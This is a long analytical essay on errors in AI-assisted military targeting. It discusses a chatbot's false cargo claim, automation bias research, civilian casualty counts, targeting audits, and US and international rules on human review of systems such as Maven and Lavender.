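It is uncertain how much a label saying "written with AI" would have helped. Such a label made little difference to the doctors in the experiment Sánchez describes, but the Israeli personnel tested for *Black Box Warfare* were warier of software.

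Labels would also let a military measure the error rate of AI-assisted reports, which it can't do without knowing which reports those are. Suppose a command receives 200 reports written with AI, 10% of which are wrong, and 800 written without it, 2% of which are wrong. Overall, 36 of the 1,000 reports are wrong, or 3.6%. An officer who can't tell the two kinds apart would expect about one in 28 AI-assisted reports to be wrong, when the actual rate is one in 10.

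Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that long before AI, bad officers failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see the source. Veteran officials told CNN that AI increases the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to the tools may trust them too readily.

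### Why 15,000 confirmations can be worth one

The chatbot got a fact wrong, but software can also mislead an analyst with items that are all true. Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave an example in an interview published on the night of the November 2026 midterm elections. Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی* gives an account of it in Persian. The outlet is linked to the Iranian state and has an interest in criticising American targeting, but the reasoning can be judged separately from its source.

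In the example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may have a military connection. They show confirmation bias by asking an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. The system can return 15,000 apparent confirmations within seconds, and the house may still be the wrong target.

The Young Journalists Club article adds that many of the 15,000 items could come from one original source. To see why this matters, suppose the analyst first gives the house a 10% chance of being a military site, which is odds of 1 to 9. An informant then says that the pickup belongs to a fighter. Informants like this one say so 80% of the time when the house is a military site and 20% of the time when it is not. The statement is four times as likely if the house is a military site, so the odds become 4 to 9.

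| Evidence | Odds that it is a military site | Probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One informant | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Five informants with unrelated chances of error | 1,024 to 9 | 99% |
| One informant, copied into five databases | 4 to 9 | 31% |

Each independent informant multiplies the odds by four, so five multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. Copies of one informant's statement don't raise the odds further, because if the original is wrong, all the copies are wrong too. With 15,000 copies, the probability would still be 31%. An analyst who sees only a count of matching records could easily mistake the fourth row for the third.

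Independent items can also mislead if the system searches only for supporting evidence. A pickup that drives around a town for a month will pass military posts and park near the homes of suspects. The analyst needs to know how many items the same search would return for an ordinary pickup in the same neighbourhood. If it would also return about 15,000, the search has found no evidence, and the probability stays at 10%.

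The analyst in the ship case may have made a similar mistake by asking whether the material could be part of a nuclear weapon, which suggests an answer, instead of asking what it was. The published accounts do not give the wording of the question. The mix of sources may also have been misleading, because a manifest, open sources and intercepted messages can look like three kinds of evidence that agree. If the other sources showed only who owned the ship and where it was going, the claim about its cargo depended entirely on the manifest.

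### Research on reliance on chatbots

Defense One summarises two studies from early 2026 that suggest chatbots encourage both false confidence and a lack of checking. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence does, making them more confident but no closer to the truth. If the same happens to intelligence analysts, they could become surer of a hunch just by discussing it with a chatbot, even without 15,000 search results.

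Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who used language models spent less and less time checking the answers or using their own judgement. According to Defense One, they relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Vicente and Matute saw something similar in their experiments with an invented disease.

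Defense One gives no sample sizes or error rates for either study, so its account is some evidence that the tendency exists but doesn't show how often a trained analyst would give in to it. "Cognitive surrender" also may not describe the ship case, since the analyst may have sincerely believed the chatbot.

Checking a chatbot's answer can also take far more work than glancing at a gauge, as Skitka's students could do. To check the claim about the cargo, the analyst would have had to go back to the manifest and the other sources and work out what the material was, which is much of the work the chatbot was supposed to save.

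### Why officials caught the mistake

Keating points out that the public does not know how officials discovered the error. In CNN's account, they learned about the chatbot after looking into the report, so distrust of AI probably did not prompt them to look into it.

The high stakes are a more likely reason. A report that a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components is rare and alarming, and a senior officer about to risk a confrontation with China has a strong reason to ask for the evidence. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced had no comparable reason to stop at any particular one.

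Officials could also check the chatbot's answer by reading the manifest themselves or asking a specialist about the material. They probably had more time than the Patriot crews too, because cargo ships are slow and the United States could choose when to board.

If these explanations are right, the same check would be less dependable for ordinary reports. If the false report had described an Iranian ship carrying rifles, fewer people might have asked to see the manifest. The type of operation also matters, because a boarding party would have inspected the cargo and found the mistake, though perhaps after a fight, while a missile could have sunk the ship along with the evidence of the mistake.

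Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate both the ship report and Minab. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they also want to know whether there have been other serious, undisclosed targeting failures. Two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the ship in a letter to President Trump. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that they asked for a closed-door briefing on subjects including the retention of AI-related documents. If the analyst's conversation with the chatbot still exists, it would show what the analyst asked and whether the chatbot's answers included any caveats that the finished report left out.

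## Checking error rates from outside the military

Officials discovered the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship because they could check what the report was based on. People outside a military can seldom do that. Reporters, researchers and auditors have visited bomb sites, obtained leaked records, questioned spokespeople and used the legal powers of inspectors. They have learned a good deal about how many civilians die and how poorly some militaries track those deaths, but not how often a targeting system nominates the wrong person or building.

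### The records an audit needs

An auditor would need every nomination, including the ones that reviewers rejected. Each record should include the software's score, that day's threshold, the evidence on the screen, the length of the review and the decision. In Airwars' invented case, the record would show that Christo's score of seven just met the threshold, and that the analyst had three minutes and skipped part of the evidence. If the log recorded only "confirmed", an auditor couldn't distinguish this review from a careful one.

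The auditor would also need the ground truth for a random sample. The auditor, not the unit that used the software, should draw the sample and include rejected nominations and some people with low scores. The evidence should come from sources the software did not use, such as captured membership records or interviews after the fighting. Some cases will stay unresolved, and counting them as correct would hide mistakes. If an auditor checked 300 names and found 240 right, 30 wrong and 30 unresolved, the error rate in the sample would be between 10% and 20%.

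Outside investigators usually have to start from strikes, because rejected nominations leave no physical evidence. They therefore can't tell how many of the system's errors reviewers caught. Suppose two armies each strike 100 targets, and 10 of each army's targets are wrong. In the first army, the system nominated only those 100 targets and reviewers approved them all. In the second, the system nominated 200 targets and reviewers rejected 100, all of them wrong. Investigators who examined every strike would find a 10% error rate in both armies, even though the second army's system was wrong 55% of the time and its reviewers caught 100 of its 110 errors.

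| | Army A | Army B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 900 |
| Wrong nominations | 190 | 90 |
| Wrong nominations that reviewers reject | 100 | 0 |
| Strikes | 900 | 900 |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 90 | 90 |

An investigator who visited every strike site could find that two armies each hit the wrong target 10% of the time, for different reasons. Army A's software might be wrong in 19% of cases, with reviewers catching more than half of the mistakes, while Army B's software is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch none. Army A would mainly need better software and Army B would need better review, but nobody could tell this from the strikes.

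The military's own records of strikes can also mislead, if soldiers count the dead as fighters by default. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a battalion in Rafah that killed around 100 Palestinians and recorded them all as terrorists. One of its officers testified that all but two were unarmed. An intelligence source told the magazine, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." Haaretz found that only 10 of 200 people whom the army had described as terrorists in another area were verifiable Hamas operatives. An unarmed man can still belong to an armed group, and neither account mentions Lavender or the Gospel. But an auditor who treated such records as the ground truth would find almost no errors in any target list.

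The auditor also can't just ask the software's users to label the sample, because they may have started making the same mistakes as the software, as Vicente and Matute's participants did. The problem could get worse if software also helps to assess the strikes. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. Such an assistant might find witness reports that busy staff had overlooked. But if it mostly read the intelligence that had led to the strike, it would probably repeat the original mistake.

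### What investigators found at bomb sites

Airwars compiles a file on each reported incident from local news, social media and its own interviews. It estimates at least 8,000 civilian deaths in the American-led war against Islamic State, while the coalition acknowledged about 1,400. The gap is partly due to the two sides accepting different evidence. In an April 2017 case that Airwars lists, the coalition dismissed a social media claim of civilian casualties at Anah, in Iraq, saying it had carried out no strikes in the area that day. That is a good reason if the coalition's strike log was complete and had the right locations, but outsiders couldn't check it.

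A count that starts from public claims will also miss deaths that nobody posted about. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal avoided this problem in *The Uncounted* (The New York Times Magazine, 2017) by visiting the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, whether or not anyone had complained about the strikes. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures implied one in 157. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no Islamic State target nearby.

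Together, those two findings suggest that roughly one strike in ten killed civilians and had no visible military target. This is probably as close as fieldwork can come to a rate of commission errors, but it is only a rough guide. Fighters may have left before the journalists arrived, and the areas the journalists could reach may not have been typical of the war. They also saw the results of targeting decisions, not the nominations behind them. The strikes took place before Maven was in use, so people were choosing wrong targets at a high rate without it.

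Fieldwork also depends on access, which most foreign journalists did not have in Iran. The Intercept reported that in May 2026 the top American commander for the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. That claim is hard to accept as a general excuse, because Airwars, which has no spy satellites, established the names of 157 people who died in Minab.

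However, the names of the dead do not show why a building was on a target list. Soon after the Minab strike, an outside expert told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that an AI error was possible. She could not say more because she did not know what intelligence the system received or how it generated targets. Most of what has since emerged on those points came from officials, not from the strike site.

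### A leaked list of fighters

Leaks can reveal records that fieldwork would not uncover. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published figures from a classified Israeli database of 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. As of May 2025, the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and another 1,570 as probably dead. Sources said intelligence staff had attached a specific piece of evidence to each death listed as certain.

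The reporters compared these 8,900 deaths with the 53,000 that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. On those figures, about 83% of the dead were civilians, or 86% if only fighters whose deaths were certain are counted. The database leaves out fighters whom nobody had identified and gunmen who belonged to neither group. If 5,000 of the dead were in those categories, the civilian share would fall to 74%. But the ministry's total probably missed many deaths, which could raise the share again.

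The 83% is the share of the dead who were civilians, not the error rate of Israel's target lists. If an army makes 100 strikes from a perfect list and each kills the intended fighter and five bystanders, 500 of the 600 dead are civilians, or 83%. If the list is instead wrong half the time and each strike kills the person named and two bystanders, 250 of the 300 dead are civilians, which is also 83%. In Gaza, many people also died in attacks that did not start from a list of names.

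The civilian share of deaths can change even when the target list does not. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported an estimate by the conflict monitor ACLED that civilians were about 94% of those killed in the offensive that began in March 2025. ACLED counted differently, so its estimate is not directly comparable with the earlier figure. Even a real rise could have come from heavier bombs or looser rules rather than worse identification of targets.

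The database could also hide mistakes in a target list. If intelligence staff had wrongly entered a man as a member and the army then killed him, the database would count him among the 8,900 fighters. According to the sources, the names came from the armed groups' own documents, which would be much better evidence than a score derived from phone records. The reporters could not verify those documents, and they obtained only totals without names, so they could not check any entry.

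The leak was more useful for testing Israeli leaders' public claims. In January 2025 the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, claimed that the army had killed 20,000 militants, more than twice the number in the database four months later. Sources traced some of the high claims to an estimate of about 17,000 by the army's Southern Command, which had no list of names and relied largely on officers' reports. Some of the difference must be fighters whom nobody identified, but the army's intelligence staff could name only about half as many dead fighters as its commanders had reported.

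The database also helps assess Lavender's reported precision of 90%, which implies that the armed groups had at least 33,300 members. That looks quite possible, since the database lists 47,653 names. But the list may include people who joined during the war, and American intelligence put Hamas's new recruits at 15,000. Without them, about 32,700 names would remain, slightly fewer than the 90% figure requires. The leak therefore makes that figure more plausible without confirming it.

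The army's first statement to the reporters did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its reply and called the figures incorrect, without providing others.

### Asking about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

Reporters can also ask a military whether it used AI in a particular strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a deadly drone attack on a US base in Jordan. A strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away.

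This case was promising because an official had already linked that night's strikes to AI. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms had helped narrow down the targets, according to The National's *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen* (2024). She told Bloomberg (2024) that Maven helped find potential targets but did not verify them, and that a person checked every step involving AI. She added that "it tends to be pretty obvious when something is off". That may be true when a haystack is labelled as a tank, but an error is much less likely to be obvious when the target is an ordinary-looking car that stands out only because of who owns it.

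The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. When reporters asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point", according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent. The spokesperson then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described.

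The two answers, which Airwars treats as an apparent contradiction, could both be true. An investigation will find no indication of AI if nobody recorded its use and the investigators did not ask. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, including some of the more than 1,000 that The New York Times obtained after Khan's freedom of information requests. It says the assessments have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. The record is therefore almost useless for measuring software errors, although obtaining it was a great success for public access.

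The spokesperson's statement shows only that the spokesperson could not match this strike to Moore's group of 85. Someone else in the military might be able to, because a targeting cell might still have its Maven records from that night. The reporters put their questions to a press office, which had no obligation to search for those records.

Even a clear "yes" would not have shown that AI made a mistake. If the car was a lawful target, the software may have identified it correctly, and al-Rawi may have died because nobody saw him or because someone accepted the risk. If the car was the wrong target, the error could have come from Maven, another source or vetting. The strike could fairly be called AI-assisted in all of these cases, but only a misidentification by the software would count towards its error rate.

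An Airwars file names the victims as al-Rawi and a second man, Sattar al-Jughaifi. Most sources said neither belonged to a militant group, but one listed both as martyrs of a brigade. In a report, the US acknowledged two civilian deaths that day but did not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or in a separate incident in Syria. The condolence letter is good evidence that al-Rawi was a civilian, but establishing even that much about one man required the family's testimony, local reporting and an official admission.

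With better records, the reporters could have answered their question quickly. In 2025, the then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Project Maven, said the agency used AI so often that it had a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that disclosure into the record of each strike, a later investigator could at least find the strikes that began with a machine's suggestion. The investigator would still need the review log to learn whether the suggestion had affected the decision.

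### What official inspectors could see

Government inspectors have security clearances and legal powers that reporters lack. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026) examined the department's 2022 plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, which had 11 objectives and 133 actions. The inspectors found that the department had made real progress up to February 2025 but had not fully completed any of the objectives by the end of September 2025.

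One objective of the plan was to reduce target misidentification and cognitive bias. The military had standardised the words it uses for levels of confidence, for example in intelligence reports, but not how confident an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified. Without a common standard, one command might demand near certainty while another accepts a strong suspicion, and their error rates would not be comparable. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, objected that the plan had called only for common terms. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, whose job includes challenging target identifications, but then stopped funding its instructors.

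The inspectors found similar gaps in what happens after a strike. The Joint Staff had set no minimum standard for civilian-harm assessments, such as a list of questions to answer or sources to consult. The Army had been building a database to store reports of harm in a single format, but stopped funding it before the planned launch in October 2025. The inspectors described the database as on track in one part of their report, but wrote in another that users had found it unusable in tests. It was still unfinished when the Army cancelled it, so it was not yet a working source of error rates.

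Policy officials also refused to let the inspectors observe a meeting of the plan's steering committee or use the software that tracked the plan's progress. One official said the tracking data were incomplete and inaccurate anyway. Protecting sources can hardly be the whole explanation, since a progress tracker for a published plan is far less sensitive than an informant's name.

A former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash". The legal website Just Security noted concerns about the watchdog's independence, because its previous head was abruptly dismissed and the successor had ties to the Trump administration. It also noted that many of the findings matched earlier outside research. "Whitewash" seems too strong for a report this critical, but the report examined whether the Pentagon had carried out a plan,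 so it was never going to produce an error rate.

The watchdog has also looked more directly at targeting. In February 2026 it issued a classified *Management Advisory* urging the Pentagon to standardise its targeting terms and adopt other good practices. Little is public beyond the advisory's title and the fact that it contains two recommendations. DoD OIG says no redacted version is available and tells readers to file a freedom of information request. In May it announced an evaluation of how US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America, carries out its targeting cycle.

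The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says that the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February. Auditors selected ten, including automatic target recognition, and surveyed one official about each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives their answers from the summer of 2025. Seven officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

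These answers describe plans rather than results. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and an official who promises monitoring may not yet have any data. A team that has found no risks may have a very safe system or may not have looked for any. GAO also cautioned that ten cases cannot represent the whole department. The survey is most useful for showing that, for three of the ten systems, the official whom auditors asked could not say whether anyone would watch for errors.

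The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI call for real-time monitoring, but they come from a memo and are not binding, as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles. The office that promotes the principles had filled three of its ten posts and had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

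An auditor may not know which systems to ask about. Other federal agencies must inventory their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, according to GAO. A 2022 GAO review found that the department's own inventory left out classified activities, and officials told GAO in 2026 that the true total was probably above 378.

### What a military could disclose without exposing sources

Militaries have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. A target file can reveal that an informant was in a particular room, or that an army can read a particular messaging app. If Hamas members learned that belonging to a certain WhatsApp group raised their score, they could leave the group. An enemy might use a published error rate as propaganda, and releasing witness statements too early can damage an investigation.

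These reasons apply strongly to files and software settings and much less to totals. Precision is also safer to publish than sensitivity. An enemy who reads that 10% of sampled nominations were wrong learns that the army makes mistakes, but not how to cause one. A report that the software misses 70% of vehicles in snow, however, could help the enemy decide when to move its vehicles.

| Information | Who could see it | Main risk |
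|---|---|---|
| Number of nominations and share rejected, by quarter | The public | Reveals the pace of work |
| Typical review time, and share of reviews under a minute | The public | Embarrassment |
| Results of a random sample: right, wrong and unresolved | The public | Propaganda |
| Share of real targets missed, by weather and terrain | Cleared inspectors | Shows an enemy how to hide |
| Features and thresholds behind a score | Cleared inspectors | Lets people change their habits to avoid detection |
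| Individual files and review logs | Cleared inspectors | Could expose an informant or a method |

Militaries already publish figures on the pace of their attacks when they want to show strength, as Israel and the White House did with their totals of targets attacked in Gaza and Iran. If those totals are safe to publish, the share of nominations that reviewers rejected seems safe too. Very small numbers are an exception. If a command considered only three people in a month, announcing that it had rejected one might warn the other two, so the published figure should combine several months or commands.

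Secrecy doesn't keep damaging figures out of circulation, which weakens the argument that publishing them would feed propaganda. Lavender's 10% error rate became widely known without the details outsiders would need to judge it. Protecting an inquiry can justify delaying the release of interviews about Minab, but not of a quarterly count of rejected nominations.

American law provides a model for regular disclosure. It requires the Pentagon to publish an annual report on its civilian protection centre. The latest, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), cost about $2,450 by the department's estimate. Checking whether several hundred nominations were correct would cost far more, but publishing counts that the software already stores should not. For the secret material, inspectors would need the right to draw their own sample and open any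 file in it, since officials refused the Pentagon's watchdog access despite its clearances.

Israel may already have enough data for a rough check of Lavender. A cleared inspector could take a random sample of the people Lavender marked, look for each of them in the intelligence database and publish only the percentage found, without revealing names or sources. The percentage would need careful interpretation, because captured documents can be incomplete and Lavender's developers may have used some of them for training. A missing name would justify reviewing the person's file but would not prove that the person was a civilian.

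## Rules for human review and remedies for over-reliance

The main legal rule on checking a target is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. It requires everyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever software they use, to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty as customary law, which binds every state. Newer texts deal specifically with AI or autonomous weapons, but not all of them cover software that only recommends targets.

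| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify targets | Binding | Yes |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | Mostly not |
| US targeting doctrine, revised April 2026 | Official guidance | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Non-binding pledge | Yes |
| Geneva draft text, May 2025 | None yet | No |

"Feasible" roughly means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a Patriot crew with one minute is required to check less than a planner with a month. The rule sets no minimum number of minutes, sources or reviewers. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but does not explicitly limit where they may use AI in making those decisions. Defense Secretary Hegseth told senators in spring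 2026 that "humans make decisions", which would be true even if an officer confirmed every name after 20 seconds.

### American policy

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, governs how the department develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). These systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). The directive covers some target recommendations, because a semi-autonomous weapon may point out targets to its operator. But Maven falls largely outside the directive because it draws up targets for many kinds of weapon and is not part of any one of them.

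The House Armed Services Committee wants to close this gap. Its version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports oversight but expects it will be hard to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the software improves.

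The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the update was due by 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

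The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine addresses over-reliance more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, quotes the doctrine's warning "to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". The doctrine also envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, which is the job Hawley thought people did very poorly with the Patriot.

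### The Political Declaration and the Geneva talks

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. In the passage that Kahn and colleagues quote, governments commit to training people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This commitment applies well to target reviewers, but nobody can enforce it, and training is the only remedy in the passage.

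The May 2025 Geneva text goes further, calling for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias. A military could hardly detect the bias without measuring how often its reviewers accept mistakes. But diplomats drafted the text for lethal autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these weapons select and attack targets without human intervention in those steps. The text may therefore not cover Lavender, because an officer who approves its names is intervening, even if he never rejects one.

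The experts continued working on the text until September 2026. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed that month's draft for combining prohibitions and regulations with an emphasis on the human role. The group's final report set out "elements for an instrument" that governments could use as a basis for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

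On 21 November, governments agreed to spend two years working on such an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in October.

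Even a binding agreement might therefore leave out Maven and Lavender. Separate UN discussions cover military AI as a whole, which makes them a more natural place to discuss target lists, but they are informal exchanges, not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) contains recommendations for a round of these discussions held in June.

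### How speed and scale erode verification

The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argued in 2025 that the speed and scale of AI-assisted targeting erode verification. Kahn and colleagues cite them among scholars who fear that operators will turn from active decision-makers into passive recipients of the software's output.

The duty to verify targets depends on what is feasible, so a reviewer with less time may be required to check less. But the duty also binds the planners who choose the number of targets and reviewers, and they should not be able to excuse poor checking with a shortage of time that they created. War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by the 1,000 American strikes on the first day of the Iran war and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes that one person reviews every target in turn; fifty people working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each.

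Even with enough time for each file, a reviewer who approves hundreds of correct nominations has less and less reason to expect a wrong one. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) questions whether people who approve only the final output, without examining the data and assumptions behind it, have meaningful control. It adds that more operations could strain the reviews that follow strikes. After the mistaken 2021 strike in Kabul, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. War on the Rocks warns that the military will lose this way of learning if nobody can trace how the software chose a target.

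Witnesses also told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) has two people from universities or think tanks and one each from the Institute for Innovative Governance, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Amnesty and Human Rights Watch called for binding rules on autonomous weapons before the Geneva conference. The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the people who run the current review process did not have to defend it.

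Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he told a conference that people must first be confident it will direct violence only where they intend, AP reported. He and the witnesses agree that people should stay in control, but the witnesses doubt that a human signature proves people are in control.

### Software that helps people check

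When software saves time, an army could keep its number of targets the same and spend much of that time checking them.

Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could also automatically compare target records with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review, NDTV reports. This would probably have flagged the school in Minab, which maps had marked for years. But commanders there reportedly approved targets despite warnings about old records. A check would be more useful if its warning included the specific problem ("public maps show a school here") and the target stayed off the list until someone resolved the discrepancy.

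*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a targeting mistake that people made without AI. Ray Ramos was leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when intercepted radio messages, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, but they engaged the wrong location and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he still opposes letting a machine make the decision. His view of what the software might have done is a guess, but the case shows that several human sources can agree and be wrong.

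An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team" that keeps challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This could help tired reviewers who have stopped looking for objections. The article acknowledges that questioning the software's reasoning may use up the time it saves. A red team that relied on the same outdated database would miss the same school, so it needs its own sources. If it objected to most targets, reviewers would soon ignore it.

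### Training and warnings

Six bills introduced in the US Senate in May and June 2026 deal with military AI. Most would require training in what a system can and cannot do, but Just Security notes that they do not specify what effective training should include or how it should address automation bias. One, from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require the Pentagon to study when AI improves people's performance and when it weakens their skills.

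The evidence that training helps is encouraging but limited. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than members of the public did, though their education may not be the reason. General warnings seem to have little effect. The students in Skitka's study knew their aid was imperfect but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Most participants in Vicente and Matute's study noticed mistakes, but many of them copied the mistakes anyway.

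Practice in spotting specific mistakes looks more promising. Reviewers could work through old files in which a fighter had given his phone to his brother, or a barracks had become a clinic. The Patriot crews had no training in spotting false alarms, so even a few such exercises would have been an improvement. But such practice works only for mistakes the trainers already know about.

### Changing what reviewers see

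Reviewers could record their own verdict before seeing the software's answer. In the datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people who did this usually kept their correct answers, but this practice did little to help the radiologists in Milan or Holbrook's participants. It probably protects people only if they have good evidence of their own.

The software's advice is also hard to hide when the queue contains only files it nominated, because reviewers know it classified each one as a target even if they can't see the score. Mixing in files that the software did not nominate would solve this but add work.

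Showing uncertainty can help when the software's confidence is a reliable guide. The Nottingham radiologists cleared more healthy cases with a tool that gave each prompt a suspicion score, even when its prompts were false alarms. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require extra human review of uncertain or unusual outputs, according to Just Security. This would use limited time sensibly, but it would miss errors made with high confidence. The Air Force's experimental system had very high confidence even though it was usually wrong, so few of its errors would have gone for extra review.

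An explanation of why the software reached its answer is most useful when it points to something the reviewer can check, such as "listed as military in a 2013 record, no later confirmation". A list of suspicious phone calls is less useful if the reviewer can't find out who was holding the phone. In the *Black Box Warfare* experiment, extra detail removed participants' greater wariness of software, which is an improvement only if the software is right. A test of explanations should therefore include wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and measure how often reviewers reject them.

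### Review time and second reviewers

A minimum review time would prevent 20-second approvals, but the evidence that time alone helps is weak. Holbrook's participants could look at the unmarked building for as long as they liked, but it gave them no clue. An officer could also open a file, leave it unread and approve it half an hour later. A better rule would combine the minimum with specific tasks, such as examining a recent image and finding one source that the software did not use. Commanders would need an exception for real emergencies and would have to record each use.

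A second reviewer catches more errors only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and each reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. One reviewer leaves 50 errors. Adding a second cuts that to 25 if their misses are unrelated, but leaves all 50 if both overlook the same ones. A second reviewer can also increase the number of real targets missed. If either reviewer can veto a strike and each wrongly rejects 10% of the 900 real targets, independently of the other, the number rejected rises from 90 to 171.

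Skitka's two-person crews, who shared the same aid, did no better than individuals. Berger's arrangement hid the machine's answer from the second person, but improved accuracy only slightly. A second reviewer in targeting should therefore see neither the machine's score nor the first reviewer's verdict, and should have some independent evidence, such as a fresh translation of the original message.

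### Planted false cases

These remedies are of little use unless a military can tell whether they work. Airport security tests its screeners with software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A military could similarly add made-up, incorrect target nominations to its reviewers' queue, provided the system removed every one before anyone assigned a weapon.

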